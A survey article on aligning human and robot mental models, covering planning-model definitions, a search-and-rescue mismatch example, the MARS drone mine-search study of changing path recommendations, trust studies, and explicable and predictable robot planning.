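# Mental Model Alignment Between Humans and Robots

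## What a mental model is and how people and robots come to disagree

Mental model alignment between humans and robots is a topic in robotics that draws on cognitive psychology and research into human teams. People who work with a robot form expectations of what it will do or advise. The robot computes its plan from data and objectives that they may not share, so its actions or advice can differ from what they expected. They may then halt a robot that is working correctly, ask it for something it cannot do, or ignore sound advice. Alignment means both the process of reducing such differences and the state in which any that remain no longer affect the task.

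Researchers disagree about how to align the mental models of people and robots. Some would have the robot act as people expect. Others would have it explain its plan, either routinely or only when it does something unexpected, and others would let either side correct the other. All of these proposals assume an account of what the person has in mind, what the robot has in memory, and how a plan follows from each.

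### From psychology to robot teams

A mental model is an internal representation of the world, a task or another agent that its holder uses to predict and decide. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the psychological theory, traces the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described a reasoner forming a "diagram" of a situation and testing it by mental experiment. Robotics inherited its version of the idea from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" in its head, both of external reality and of its own possible actions, can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. For example, an engineer can work out in thought whether a bridge will bear a train, instead of building several and testing each. On this account, a model must work in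 the same way as its object in the respects that matter at the moment, but it need not look like the object. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for instance, is a set of pulleys on levers. Because Craik took so many of his examples from machines, the theory extends easily from minds to robots. Craik also warned that a working model, because it differs from the thing it imitates, is "bound somewhere to break down".

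Doyle and Ford (1997) open *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* with a complaint that Rouse and Morris had made in 1986, that the term "mental model" was widely used but rarely defined explicitly. Luebbers (2024), in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, defines it broadly as any abstract representation of reality used for reasoning and making decisions in a given environment. This definition covers both a person's tacit picture of a task and a robot's explicit data structures, although the two differ in how others can learn what they contain. An engineer can read a robot's model out of its memory, but anyone who wants to know a person's model must infer it from what the person says and does.

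Researchers who study human teams extended the idea of a mental model from individuals to teams. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) draw on a 1993 synthesis by Cannon-Bowers and colleagues for the notion of a shared mental model. This is the knowledge that team members have in common about the task (goals, procedures, equipment, constraints) and about the team itself (roles, norms, expertise). Members can share a mental model without all knowing the same things. In a scientific team, for example, the person who gathers the data and the statistician who reviews the analysis can know quite different things and still coordinate, provided each understands what the other is responsible for.

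The case for studying mental model alignment in robotics rests heavily on a correlation. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), like much other writing on robot teams, cites a 2000 study by Mathieu and colleagues in which teams whose members had more similar mental models performed better. Those teams were human, and working well together may have led the better teams to think alike, so the finding is a reason to study alignment with robots but does not show that alignment will improve a human-robot team. Interest still grew once engineers began to treat robots as teammates, which Luebbers places in the past twenty years. Before that, a robot usually either ran by itself or was steered remotely by an operator.

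Situation awareness, which is easy to confuse with a mental model, is a grasp of what is happening now, what it means and what may happen next. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) explains that mental models are stored in long-term memory, and situation awareness arises when a person draws the relevant parts into working memory. For example, a rescue worker's knowledge that wheeled robots cannot climb over rubble is part of a mental model, while noticing that rubble has just fallen in front of one is situation awareness. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) uses the engineer Mica Endsley's 2001 definition of shared situation awareness as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the things they all need to be aware of. Two teammates could have the same awareness of all these things and still surprise each other if they lack a shared mental model, which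 also covers how the other decides.

### Two models, two plans

Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes courses of action, provides a precise way to define disagreement. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a planning model as ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the path from P2 to P3 is clear". A is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. I is the initial state, G is the goal, and C gives every action a positive cost. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if carrying it out from I leads to a state that satisfies G. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

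Unlike a plan, a policy gives an action for every state, which suits a robot that cannot be sure where its actions will lead. Robots that compute policies usually work with a reward, a number for each state or action that is negative for costs, and look for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

When a robot works near a person, there are three such models to distinguish. The robot computes its plan from its own model. The person has a model of their own abilities and goals, which guides their actions. The person also has a model of the robot, made up of beliefs about its knowledge, abilities, costs and goals. This last model yields only the plan that the person expects from the robot, and Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that the robot may be unable to carry it out.

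A mental model mismatch is a difference between the robot's model and the human's model of the robot that makes the robot's plan differ from the one the human expects. Moorman and colleagues measure mismatch as the distance between the policy the person predicts for the robot and the policy the robot follows, plus the distance between the policy the robot predicts for the person and the policy the person follows. Reconciliation is complete when both distances fall below a small threshold, so some disagreement may remain.

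*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) uses probabilities instead. It represents the robot's model and the user's model of the robot as two networks with the same variables but possibly different probabilities. It measures the gap between them with cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. In practice, the user's network is the robot's own estimate of what the user believes about the robot, which is called second-order theory of mind. The method makes the strong assumption that people picture a robot in the same variables that its programmers chose.

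A person and a robot with identical models may still make different plans, because a person can know every relevant fact and still fail to find the best of many routes. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) lists limited inference as a separate reason why people ask robots for explanations, but focuses on differences in knowledge.

### A robot, a commander and a damaged building

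Their paper illustrates those differences with a search-and-rescue task. After a disaster, a robot has to travel through a building from waypoint P1 to P17 while a commander outside monitors it. Both start with the same map, drawn before the disaster, but the robot then gathers newer information from inside the building.

| | Robot's model | Commander's model of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| P2 to P3 | Clear | Blocked by fire |
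| P16 to P17 | Blocked | Clear |
| Door at P8 | Unlocked | Locked |
| P5 to P6 | Rubble, which the robot can clear at high cost | The same |
| Plan | P1, P2, P3, P4, P11, P13, P14, P18, P17 | P1, P7, along the corridor to P15, P16, P17 |

Each plan is optimal in the model that produced it. The commander expects the robot to set off for P7, but it heads for P2. To the commander this looks worse than inefficient, because in the commander's model the robot's second move leads into a fire. The commander's route would also fail, but only at the last step, because the path from P16 to P17 is no longer passable.

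The door at P8 shows why the definition of a mismatch refers to plans. The commander is wrong about the door, but neither route passes through it, and correcting that belief alone would change neither plan.

### Four sources of mismatch

The commander's errors concern facts about the world, and a robot can make the same kind of error. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. Its perception software may miss a green mug in full view of the user, or its model may list an appliance as open when it is closed. The user, who has the facts right, then expects an action that the robot will not attempt.

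People also misjudge a robot's abilities. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) measured one such error with Pepper, a humanoid robot whose camera has a horizontal field of view of 54.4 degrees, compared with more than 180 degrees for humans. Forty-one participants assembled a model airplane from parts and tools on the robot's table. For each object they needed, they asked the robot to hand it over if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. Without a visual aid, they judged correctly 66% of the time, and the evidence that this was better than guessing was inconclusive. They were still confident in their judgments, at 5.7 on a seven-point scale.

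When an augmented reality headset showed virtual blocks on the table at the limits of the robot's view, participants' accuracy rose to 95% but their confidence barely changed. Only about half of the participants saw this version, and they saw it after three other rounds, though nobody had told them which of their earlier guesses were right. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to people assuming that the robot has the same field of view as they do. The result is consistent with that explanation, but a wrong guess alone doesn't show what the person assumed. The nearly constant confidence is perhaps the more useful finding, since it suggests that people don't feel less sure when their model of a robot is wrong.

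A person can be right about the facts and the robot's abilities and still expect the wrong plan, because the robot's goals or costs differ from what the person supposes. In an example from the book by Sreedharan and colleagues, an observer expects a robot in a small grid of cells to go straight to the goal. But the robot's arm sticks out and might hit the wall, so a less direct path can be better. The 2019 rescue paper allows the person and the robot to have different goals but assumes that they agree on costs.

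The remaining source of disagreement is information that one side received later. It usually leads to a disagreement about facts, but both sides may have started with identical and correct models. The commander believes that P16 to P17 is clear because of a map that the disaster has put out of date. The belief about the fire cannot come from that map, so it presumably comes from a report that the robot's observations have since superseded. No briefing before the task can prevent this kind of drift. Lindley and colleagues describe the same pattern among people who work with software agents on long projects, as a cycle of building an understanding, acting on it, drifting and rebuilding. They base the cycle on two team studies and their own working practice, and have not yet tested it.

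Besch and colleagues classify mismatches by what the robot lacks. Its database may not include pineapples, or it may include mugs but the robot may not have detected the purple one in front of it. The robot may never have learned to cut an apple, or it may be temporarily unable to pour because its model does not register that it is holding the thermos. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) instead sorts the assumptions behind a person's instruction into five families: social norms, conflicts between users, the order of steps, perception and physical possibility, and the logic of the instruction itself. A mismatch exists when the person assumes a condition is met and the robot's verifiable state does not support that assumption.

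Both schemes are designed to detect when a person overestimates what the robot can do. The rescue map also contains the opposite error, since the commander thinks the robot cannot pass from P2 to P3 when it can. Besch and colleagues come closest to this case with what they call a false divergence, in which a user asks why the robot cannot pick up a thermos that it can pick up. However, they do not count this as a difference between the models.

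### Surprise at behaviour and surprise at advice

The commander in the rescue example only watches the robot move and is surprised by what it does. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), which deals with detecting failures in conversations between people and robots, counts such surprises as one kind of robot error and departures from the system's design as another. The robot that heads for P2 is working perfectly by the designer's standard but has gone wrong by the commander's.

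A recommendation is an action or path that the robot proposes for the person to take, and the person may decline it. The person compares it with the path they would have chosen, so their own model of the task matters as much as their model of the robot. Someone who doubts a recommendation has to decide at once whether to follow it and bears the consequences of a bad choice, whereas an observer who dislikes a robot's route can wait to see whether the robot arrives.

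*Explainable Guidance and Justification for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers and Hayes, 2024) describes a 2022 study in which participants searched a large space for virtual mines while a virtual drone recommended where to go. The drone's sensor kept collecting information that the participants did not have, and they often became confused and frustrated when new readings changed the recommended path.

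## What happens when a robot's recommended path suddenly changes

The drone in the 2022 study was working as designed when it directed people to turn around. Its planner, MARS (Min-entropy Algorithm for Robot-supplied Suggestions), recomputes the best path whenever new sensor readings arrive, so the best path may change from one step to the next. The drone flies where it can most reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

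### How sound advice reverses

MARS maintains a map that gives each square of the search area a probability of containing a target, which in the study was a hidden mine. The drone can detect mines, imperfectly, but only the person on the ground can defuse them. As Luebbers describes it, every turn goes through the same cycle:

1. The algorithm chooses the drone's next moves from the current map.
2. The drone flies over those squares and takes a reading at each. The algorithm then updates the map with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
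3. From the new map, the algorithm computes a policy for the person and works out the moves it implies, up to the next square where the person should try to defuse a mine.
4. The person's headset displays this guidance. The person takes an action, and the result updates the map again.

The drone's moves maximise a reward that, for each square it enters, is

R = α(0.5 − |0.5 − p|) + βΣd − 1

Here p is the probability that the square holds a mine, Σd is the sum of the distances between team members, and α and β are weights that the designers set. The first term is largest when p is 0.5, so it favours squares whose status on the map is least certain. The second favours squares far from the drone's teammates, including the person, so that the team covers more ground. As a result, the readings that redirect a person will often come from squares far from that person.

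The person's recommended moves come from a different reward, which rises with the probability that the next square holds a mine, falls if the person leaves a mine without defusing it, and includes a penalty that encourages a quick search.

A single sensor reading can change the map sharply. The sensor in the study gave a positive reading on 10% of empty squares and missed 1% of real mines. If four mines are equally likely to be anywhere on a grid of 45 squares, each square starts with about a 9% chance of containing one. One positive reading raises that to 49%. A second positive reading raises it to about 91%, but a negative one drops it to about 1%. Because 49% is also close to the probability at which the drone's reward is highest, the algorithm tends to send the drone back to the squares where another reading will change the map most. A single pass over the 41 empty squares would also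 produce about four false alarms, as many as there are mines.

Suppose a person is standing between two squares that have each had one positive reading, and the arrow points east. The drone, which moves three squares for each one the person moves, flies over the eastern square again and gets a negative reading. The best path now leads west, so the arrow reverses. Luebbers calls this a "switchback". Both recommendations were right given the readings available at the time, but the person saw only the arrow, not the readings.

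### The 2022 study

Luebbers's team tested MARS with 19 people aged 18 to 37. Each wore a Microsoft HoloLens 2, an augmented reality headset that overlaid a 9 by 5 grid of cardboard boxes on the floor. Four boxes held mines. On each turn, participants either moved one square or opened the box where they stood, which defused any mine inside. Walking away from a mine set it off, which counted against the score but did not end the round.

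Each participant played three rounds. In one, arrows marked the recommended moves. In another, a heatmap coloured each square from dark purple (a mine is unlikely) to bright yellow (a mine is likely) but did not recommend moves. The team balanced the order of these two rounds across participants. The last round always combined both displays, because participants first needed to learn each one separately.

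| | Arrows | Heatmap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (mean rank, 3 is highest) | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.52 |
| Confidence (mean rank) | 1.37 | 2.05 | 2.58 |
| Help with decisions (mean rank) | 1.37 | 2.11 | 2.53 |
| Time to finish | 253 seconds | 297 seconds | 237 seconds |
| Time per move | 8.6 seconds | 10.4 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| Compliance | 83% | not applicable | 78% |

Participants ranked the arrows significantly lower for trust than either of the other displays. But in the surveys after each round, many participants gave all three kinds of guidance 6 or 7 out of 7, so the arrows may have been the least trusted of three displays that people trusted. The only statistically significant difference in finishing time was between the combined display and the heatmap. Most participants came within a few moves of the shortest solution, so the differences in time mainly reflect how long they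 took over each move.

Participants tended to rank the arrows as the most demanding display, although the differences between pairs of displays fell just short of significance. Luebbers had expected the arrows to be less demanding than the heatmap, since following them requires no planning. Participants' comments suggest that, with no other information, they felt obliged to follow the arrows and became stressed and irritated when the path changed. One complained that they couldn't see "why the system was changing its mind". Another found the arrows frustrating because they "kept changing the suggestions".

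*Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, a 2022 follow-up by Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, reports that participants overwhelmingly found the switchbacks confusing and took them as a sign that the drone was unsure. They wanted direct paths, and an explanation when a change was necessary. The heatmap did not fully meet that need because some participants found it hard to notice changes outside their field of view.

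These comments are most of the study's evidence on sudden changes. The team did not vary the path changes experimentally, so there was no comparison group with steady arrows. Arrows and heatmaps also differ in many ways besides reversals, most obviously in that only arrows recommend a path. Participants always used the combined display last, after playing two rounds with other displays, which may explain some of their speed with it and some of its popularity.

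The team had also warned participants that the drone's sensor was unreliable, so that changing guidance would not confuse them too much. Participants were still confused, perhaps because knowing that a sensor is noisy does not help a person work out which reading has just moved the arrow.

### Confusion, distrust and refusal

Someone who complains about a switchback may not have understood it, may doubt the drone, or may be unwilling to follow it, and a person can have one of these reactions without the others. In the MARS study, the arrows ranked lowest in trust, yet compliance was slightly higher with arrows alone than with both displays. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people disobey the guidance they trust least. One participant reported always following the arrows because there was no other way to gather information.

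Many times when participants departed from the advice, they were being overcautious and trying to defuse a mine, especially early in a round. Without these cases, compliance was 90% with arrows alone and 83% with both displays, a difference that was close to significant. With arrows alone, participants who complied more finished in fewer moves (a correlation of −0.49), so following advice they could not check was usually the better choice. With both displays, the correlation was only −0.11. Luebbers suggests that departing from the path may be acceptable when a person has the information to do it well. With 19 participants, however, the two correlations could differ by chance.

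*Beyond Overt Reactions* (Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Carnegie Mellon University and BMW, distinguishes confusion from surprise and frustration. The researchers put 30 people in a simulated self-driving car whose assistant was set up to misbehave. By their definitions, an unexpected event causes surprise if the reason soon becomes clear, confusion if no clear reason appears, and frustration if it also blocks what the person is trying to do. For example, to cause surprise, the assistant played an artist whose name resembled the one requested. To cause confusion, it played an unrelated artist, and to cause frustration, it kept tuning to radio channels that played no songs.

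Participants' ratings largely fitted this scheme. They found the confusing and frustrating events more unexpected and more confusing than the surprising ones. The frustrating events differed from the confusing ones only in how frustrating participants found them. Blinking and tightened eyelids were among the facial signs that distinguished surprise from confusion, though some people barely reacted.

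These events involved music, food orders and alerts, not changes of route, and most were plain errors. Still, the definitions fit the comments about switchbacks fairly well. An arrow that reverses without a visible reason should cause confusion, and one that keeps undoing a person's progress should cause frustration. If the comparison holds, promptly showing the reason for a reversal could limit the reaction to brief surprise.

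The best evidence on distrust comes from *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), a study that measured trust before and after a robot left an agreed route. Its 82 participants, mostly university students, followed a virtual four-legged robot through a simulated military mission to collect supplies. In training, the robot led them over a bridge, as planned. During the mission, it left the route and headed towards a dried-up riverbed before participants could see the river. The robot gave half of the participants spoken updates throughout and announced that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up, while with the other half it changed course without saying anything.

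Trust fell when the robot turned without explanation but held steady when it explained the turn, leaving a gap of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Participants then read on the screen either that they had crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early, or that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. At the end, those who had succeeded trusted the robot 1.6 points more than those who had failed. Success restored much of the trust lost when the robot gave no explanation.

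The mission's outcome affected trust about equally whether or not the robot had explained itself. Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to lessen the effect of failure. The result is also awkward for anyone who wants trust to be warranted. In the failed missions, the riverbed had not fully dried up, so the robot's explanation was partly wrong, yet there was no sign that it helped trust any less than in the successful missions.

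One weakness of the design is that only the explaining robot spoke, so its voice might have raised trust regardless of what it said. Kox and colleagues reply that the spoken updates made no difference during training, when everything went as planned. A more serious limit is that participants had to stay close to the robot, which did not wait for them, so they could not refuse to follow it even if they lost trust in it.

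People may doubt a drone each time it reverses. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) examined repeated outright failures. Fifty-four people solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot that froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it had. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. After that, trust did not differ significantly between repeated and mixed failures, or between the second failure and the third. Mixed failures made the robot seem less intelligent, but only after the second failure.

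Tabatabaei and colleagues also argue that a severe failure damages trust more when it follows a mild one, because the mild one has led people to expect nothing worse. Trust did depend on the severity of both the previous and the current failure, but their test of whether the two combine in this particular way was not significant, so the claim is tentative. If switchbacks affect trust as these failures do, which is far from certain, the first switchback causes most of the damage.

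In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013), twelve people steered a small wheeled robot through mazes of one-way paths taped onto tarpaulins, walking beside it while a screen on the robot recommended turns. They were free to disobey, which allowed the experiment to study refusal. An experimenter secretly chose the recommendations, at three levels of reliability. The best advice gave the shortest route, the middling advice gave a long one, and the worst led to a dead end or an endless loop, after which the robot appeared to recalculate and recommended a short, correct path. Every participant received the best advice in the first and last of four rounds, and the other two kinds in between.

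Participants rejected 38 of 514 directions (about 7%). This understates their independence, because the experimenter adapted the advice to each participant's new position after they left the recommended path, so a decision to take a different route could count as only one refusal. Refusals rose and trust fell in the middle rounds, though neither change was significant with so few participants. In the last round, refusals fell and trust rose again. Several participants had rated their trust in the robot 10 out of 10 after the first round, but nobody did again.

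A treasure-hunt study found that compliance fell when the recommended path changed. Earlier work by Mason and colleagues and by Luebbers did not report compliance separately for those moments.

### The change itself or an apparent error

If people dislike the robot changing its advice at all, it may have to do so less often, even if the task then goes somewhat less well. If they object because the new advice looks wrong, letting them see why it is right may be enough.

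The study by Kox and colleagues supports the second account. The robot made the same turn in both groups, and trust fell only when the robot gave no reason. But the turn also departed from a plan that the team had coordinated with a helicopter pilot, and the experimenters had said it was crucial to follow that plan strictly for this reason. A silent turn could therefore look like disobedience as well as error. A drone that revises its own recommendation breaks no such agreement, so trust might fall less.

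In the maze study, Mason and colleagues had expected people to spot the dead-end advice more easily than the long route. Instead, all but one of the participants who received the dead-end advice straight after their first round followed it faithfully, whereas most participants tried to shorten the long route. Mason and colleagues suggest that this is because the dead-end route began by heading towards the finish, at the centre of the maze, and the long route began by heading away from it. If so, people judged the advice by its initial direction, which led them to resist a route that would have worked and accept one that failed. This explanation came after the results, and the sample was tiny, but it closely fits the switchback problem, in which an arrow pointing back the way a person came also seems to lead away from the goal.

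People can also think a machine is mistaken when it has made no error and changed nothing. In *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 20 people along motorways near Eindhoven in a car whose human driver sat behind a partition. They asked the passengers to imagine that the car was driving itself and gave them animal videos to watch. Some passengers were puzzled when the car braked hard with nothing visible in front. One expected the car to overtake a slow vehicle and was surprised when it stayed behind, even though it was only continuing what it had been doing. The evidence consists mainly of interviews, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people react only to change.

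Dong and colleagues add that passengers who watched the road formed firmer views of what the car should do, which could make a mismatch more noticeable. In the MARS study, however, people preferred to see more. The results may differ because people saw different kinds of information. Watching the road lets passengers form their own plan but does not explain the car's plan, whereas the heatmap in the MARS study showed the probabilities behind the drone's advice.

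In the puzzle study, participants trusted the robot more when it admitted to having misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up than when it said nothing. Admitting to a freeze had no reliable effect on trust, perhaps because many participants took the pause for processing time and didn't see it as a failure. Others blamed themselves for the robot's mistakes, doubting their own model of the task rather than the robot. When it put a piece in the wrong place, one participant concluded that they had been analysing the puzzle wrongly.

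People may still resent walking back even when they understand why the arrow has turned. Participants in the MARS study preferred paths with few changes of direction, other things being equal, and a switchback wastes steps already taken. The combined display came close to testing this, since its arrows could reverse just as abruptly while the heatmap showed why. Participants ranked it highest for trust, which suggests that seeing the reason mattered more to them than avoiding the change. However, they all saw that display last, which may have affected the ranking.

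## The view that a robot should act as people expect

People would not have to make sense of sudden changes if the robot kept to plans they already expected. Some researchers therefore want a robot to plan with two models, its own and the human's model of it, and to accept a somewhat less efficient plan to stay close to what the person expects. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could lower the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its most efficient plan, but nobody who shares the room would expect or want it.

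The case for this view is strongest when people are busy. Behaviour that fits their expectations needs no explanation and so takes none of their attention, and people who know roughly what the robot will do can plan their own work around it. Explanations may come when people have the least attention to spare, and Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, argue that they add to mental load in critical missions, especially if they correct several beliefs at once. Acting as expected may also be the better option for robots with very little bandwidth to communicate, such as the robot in a collapsed building and the rover on Mars mentioned in *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017).

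### Measuring how expected a plan is

A robot's plan is explicable if it is close to a plan that the person expects. Because the person may find several plans equally likely, Sreedharan and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest one in their book:

E(π) = max [−D(π, π′)], over all plans π′ that the person expects

Here π is the robot's plan and D is the distance between two plans. The score E reaches its highest value, zero, when the robot's plan exactly matches one the person expected. Researchers usually assume that people expect the plans that are optimal in their model of the robot.

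The robot cannot simply adopt one of those plans, which may be impossible or very expensive for it. Instead, Zhang and colleagues have it search its own model for a plan that minimises

C(π) + α × (distance from π to the expected plan)

where C is the plan's cost to the robot and α sets how much extra cost the robot will bear to be less surprising.

The result depends on how one measures distance. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) compares costs, so a plan is explicable if, in the human's model, it costs about as much as the plan the person expects. By this measure, a robot that takes the right-hand corridor does not surprise someone who expected the left-hand one if the two seem equally short to that person. Kulkarni and colleagues instead compare the contents of plans, using three distances that range from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common).

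| Distance | What it compares | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The sets of actions in the two plans, ignoring order | 1 − (actions in both ÷ actions in either) |
| Causal link | Pairs of consecutive actions in which the first makes true a fact that the second needs | 1 − (links in both ÷ links in either) |
| State sequence | The facts that are true after each step | For each step, 1 − (facts in both ÷ facts in either), averaged over the longer plan. A step with no counterpart counts as 1 |

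One of their examples shows why a single distance is not enough. A self-driving car changes lanes with three small moves to the left and then switches on its indicator. The person expects the indicator first. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0, even though any driver would find the car's behaviour odd. The state distance detects the problem. If each state records only the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the two plans' states have nothing in common after each of the first three steps and match after the fourth, so the distance is 0.75.

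To find out how much each distance matters to people, Kulkarni and colleagues showed 20 licensed drivers simulations of 40 plans and asked them to mark each of the car's actions as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions that a driver found explicable. The team then fitted regression models to predict this score from the three distances. The best, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), accounted for 90% of the variation in scores for the car and 75% for a delivery robot. Ridge regression, which adds up the distances with a weight for each, accounted for only 54% and 31%, which suggests that people's sense of what is odd is not a simple sum of differences.

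The researchers wrote the model that produced the expected plans after asking the same drivers eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20 wanted it to signal before changing lanes. Opinion was so divided on two questions, including whether the car should signal when it drifts from the centre of its lane, that the researchers left them out of the model. A mixed group of passengers may not share a single expected plan that the car could follow.

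### Searching for an expected plan

Kulkarni and colleagues use the learned score to guide what they call reconciliation search. The algorithm builds plans one action at a time from the robot's model. It keeps a list of unfinished plans and predicts a score for each by comparing it with a plan that leads to the same state in the human's model. It then extends the plan with the best score, discarding any extension that would exceed a fixed cost limit. When a plan reaches the goal, the algorithm stores it and continues searching.

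The search continues after finding a complete plan because one more action can raise or lower a plan's score. A car that turns left into a parking space has behaved as expected, but if it then switches on its left indicator, the share of explicable actions falls. An unfinished plan that has a low score may still end with a high one, so the first complete plan may not be the best. The search ends when it has tried every plan without loops that falls within the cost limit, though the designers can stop it early and use the best plan found so far.

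Despite its name, reconciliation search leaves the person's beliefs as they were, unlike model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting them.

Zhang and colleagues' earlier method learns from people's labels, so it does not need an explicit version of the human's model. People watch a plan and label each action with the task it seems to serve, such as "collect" or "store". They leave an action unlabelled if it has no apparent purpose, and the plan's explicability is the share of actions that have labels. A statistical model learns from these examples to predict how people would label new plans, and the planner favours plans with few actions predicted to go unlabelled.

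### What the experiments found

To test their method, Zhang and colleagues had a robot build towers from blocks that looked alike, although some were heavy and took more effort to lift. The robot's least-effort plan could therefore look roundabout. In one case, it built the tower on top of a heavy block to avoid moving it. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight towers. They found a purpose in 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans, compared with 77.8% in the least-effort plans. They rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the least-effort plans 6.92.

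The researchers chose towers where the optimal plan was likely to look strange, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary work. These plans looked strange only because observers could not tell which blocks were heavy. The explicable planner dealt with this by having the robot lift the heavy block, but a label on the block might have worked just as well.

Conforming to expectations made plans somewhat longer. In rover simulations, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary planner with one that favoured plans whose next task was easy to guess. The second planner's plans were also more explicable, but they were longer by less than 1% to about 12% across six sets of problems.

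Kulkarni and colleagues tested their search on 13 new driving problems, and ten people rated the results. The explicable plan scored higher than the most efficient one on every problem, though it was less efficient on seven of them. They also tested a robot that delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. Its most efficient plan was to carry a drink and a device together, but people expected separate trips because the drink might spill. Nine people also scored the explicable plans higher in this task, and all of these plans were less efficient. In this case, people's expectations included a risk that the robot's measure of efficiency left out, so meeting them also made the robot safer.

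These results show that planners can produce behaviour that observers find sensible. However, the participants watched and rated plans without working alongside the robot, so the experiments could not show whether explicable behaviour has the main claimed advantages of saving attention and helping people plan their own actions.

### Explicable, predictable and legible behaviour

There is also a conceptual reason to doubt that explicable behaviour is enough to let people plan around a robot. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish explicable behaviour from predictable and legible behaviour, and trace the latter two ideas to 2013 work on robot motion by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa.

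Suppose a person watches a robot arm reach for one of two cups side by side. If the person knows it is reaching for the right-hand cup, they will expect it to move in a straight line, so that motion is predictable. If they do not know which cup it is reaching for, they may not be able to tell from a straight path until late in the movement. Swinging out to the right first makes the path longer but lets the person rule out the left-hand cup early, which makes the motion legible.

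Now suppose the person knows the goal, but a jug stands in front of the right-hand cup and the arm can pass equally well on either side. Both paths fit the person's expectations, so both are explicable. But the person can't tell which one the arm will take until it begins to turn, which is too late for someone who wants to put a hand on the table. The book defines a partly completed plan as more predictable when there are fewer ways to finish it in the human's model. A plan is more legible when it leaves less doubt about which model the robot is using, for example which goal it has.

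A plan can also be predictable without being explicable, if it can continue in only one way but the whole route seems needlessly long. The terms are not entirely settled. Zhang and colleagues use "predictability" for how easily people can guess the robot's next task, and they compare it to legibility in motion.

Expectations are easier to model for motion than for whole tasks. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that people generally expect an arm to move as directly as it can, but have no shared intuition about the order in which a robot should deliver parcels.

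### Keeping to the current path

A recommendation creates an expectation of its own. Someone whose arrow has pointed east for three moves will probably expect it to point east on the fourth, so the rest of the current path becomes the expected plan. Plan stability means changing that plan as little as possible when new information arrives. A simple way to achieve it is to set a margin, m, and switch paths only if

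cost of the current path − cost of the new path > m

with both costs computed from the latest information. Suppose the current path needs 12 more moves and the margin is 2. A new path of 11 moves would leave the arrow where it is, but one of eight would turn it. At any moment, the path the robot keeps is at most m worse than the best path it has found.

In the mine search, such a rule would prevent switchbacks between two squares that were almost equally likely to hold a mine. It should not prevent a reversal after a negative reading over the eastern square, because a margin wide enough to do so would lead the person to open a box that was almost certainly empty. The robot also has to ignore the margin when the current path becomes dangerous. The rule can thus prevent many trivial reversals, but those that remain are the largest and perhaps the most surprising.

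Participants in the mine search preferred paths with few changes of direction, which is a reason to have some margin but does not show how wide it should be. The explicability experiments do not help determine the width, because their participants judged finished plans rather than advice that changed along the way.

### When the expected plan is impossible or unsafe

On the rescue map, the robot cannot follow the route the commander expects, because its last step is blocked. In a 2019 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues offer a compromise in which the robot clears the rubble between P5 and P6 and goes that way. This plan works in both models but is optimal in neither, because clearing the rubble takes a lot of effort.

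This standard is weaker than requiring the robot's plan to be close to the nearest expected plan. The robot need only choose the most efficient plan that would succeed in both models, whether or not the person would have thought of it. The commander will see nothing impossible in the robot's route but may well wonder why it is clearing rubble when the way through P16 seems open.

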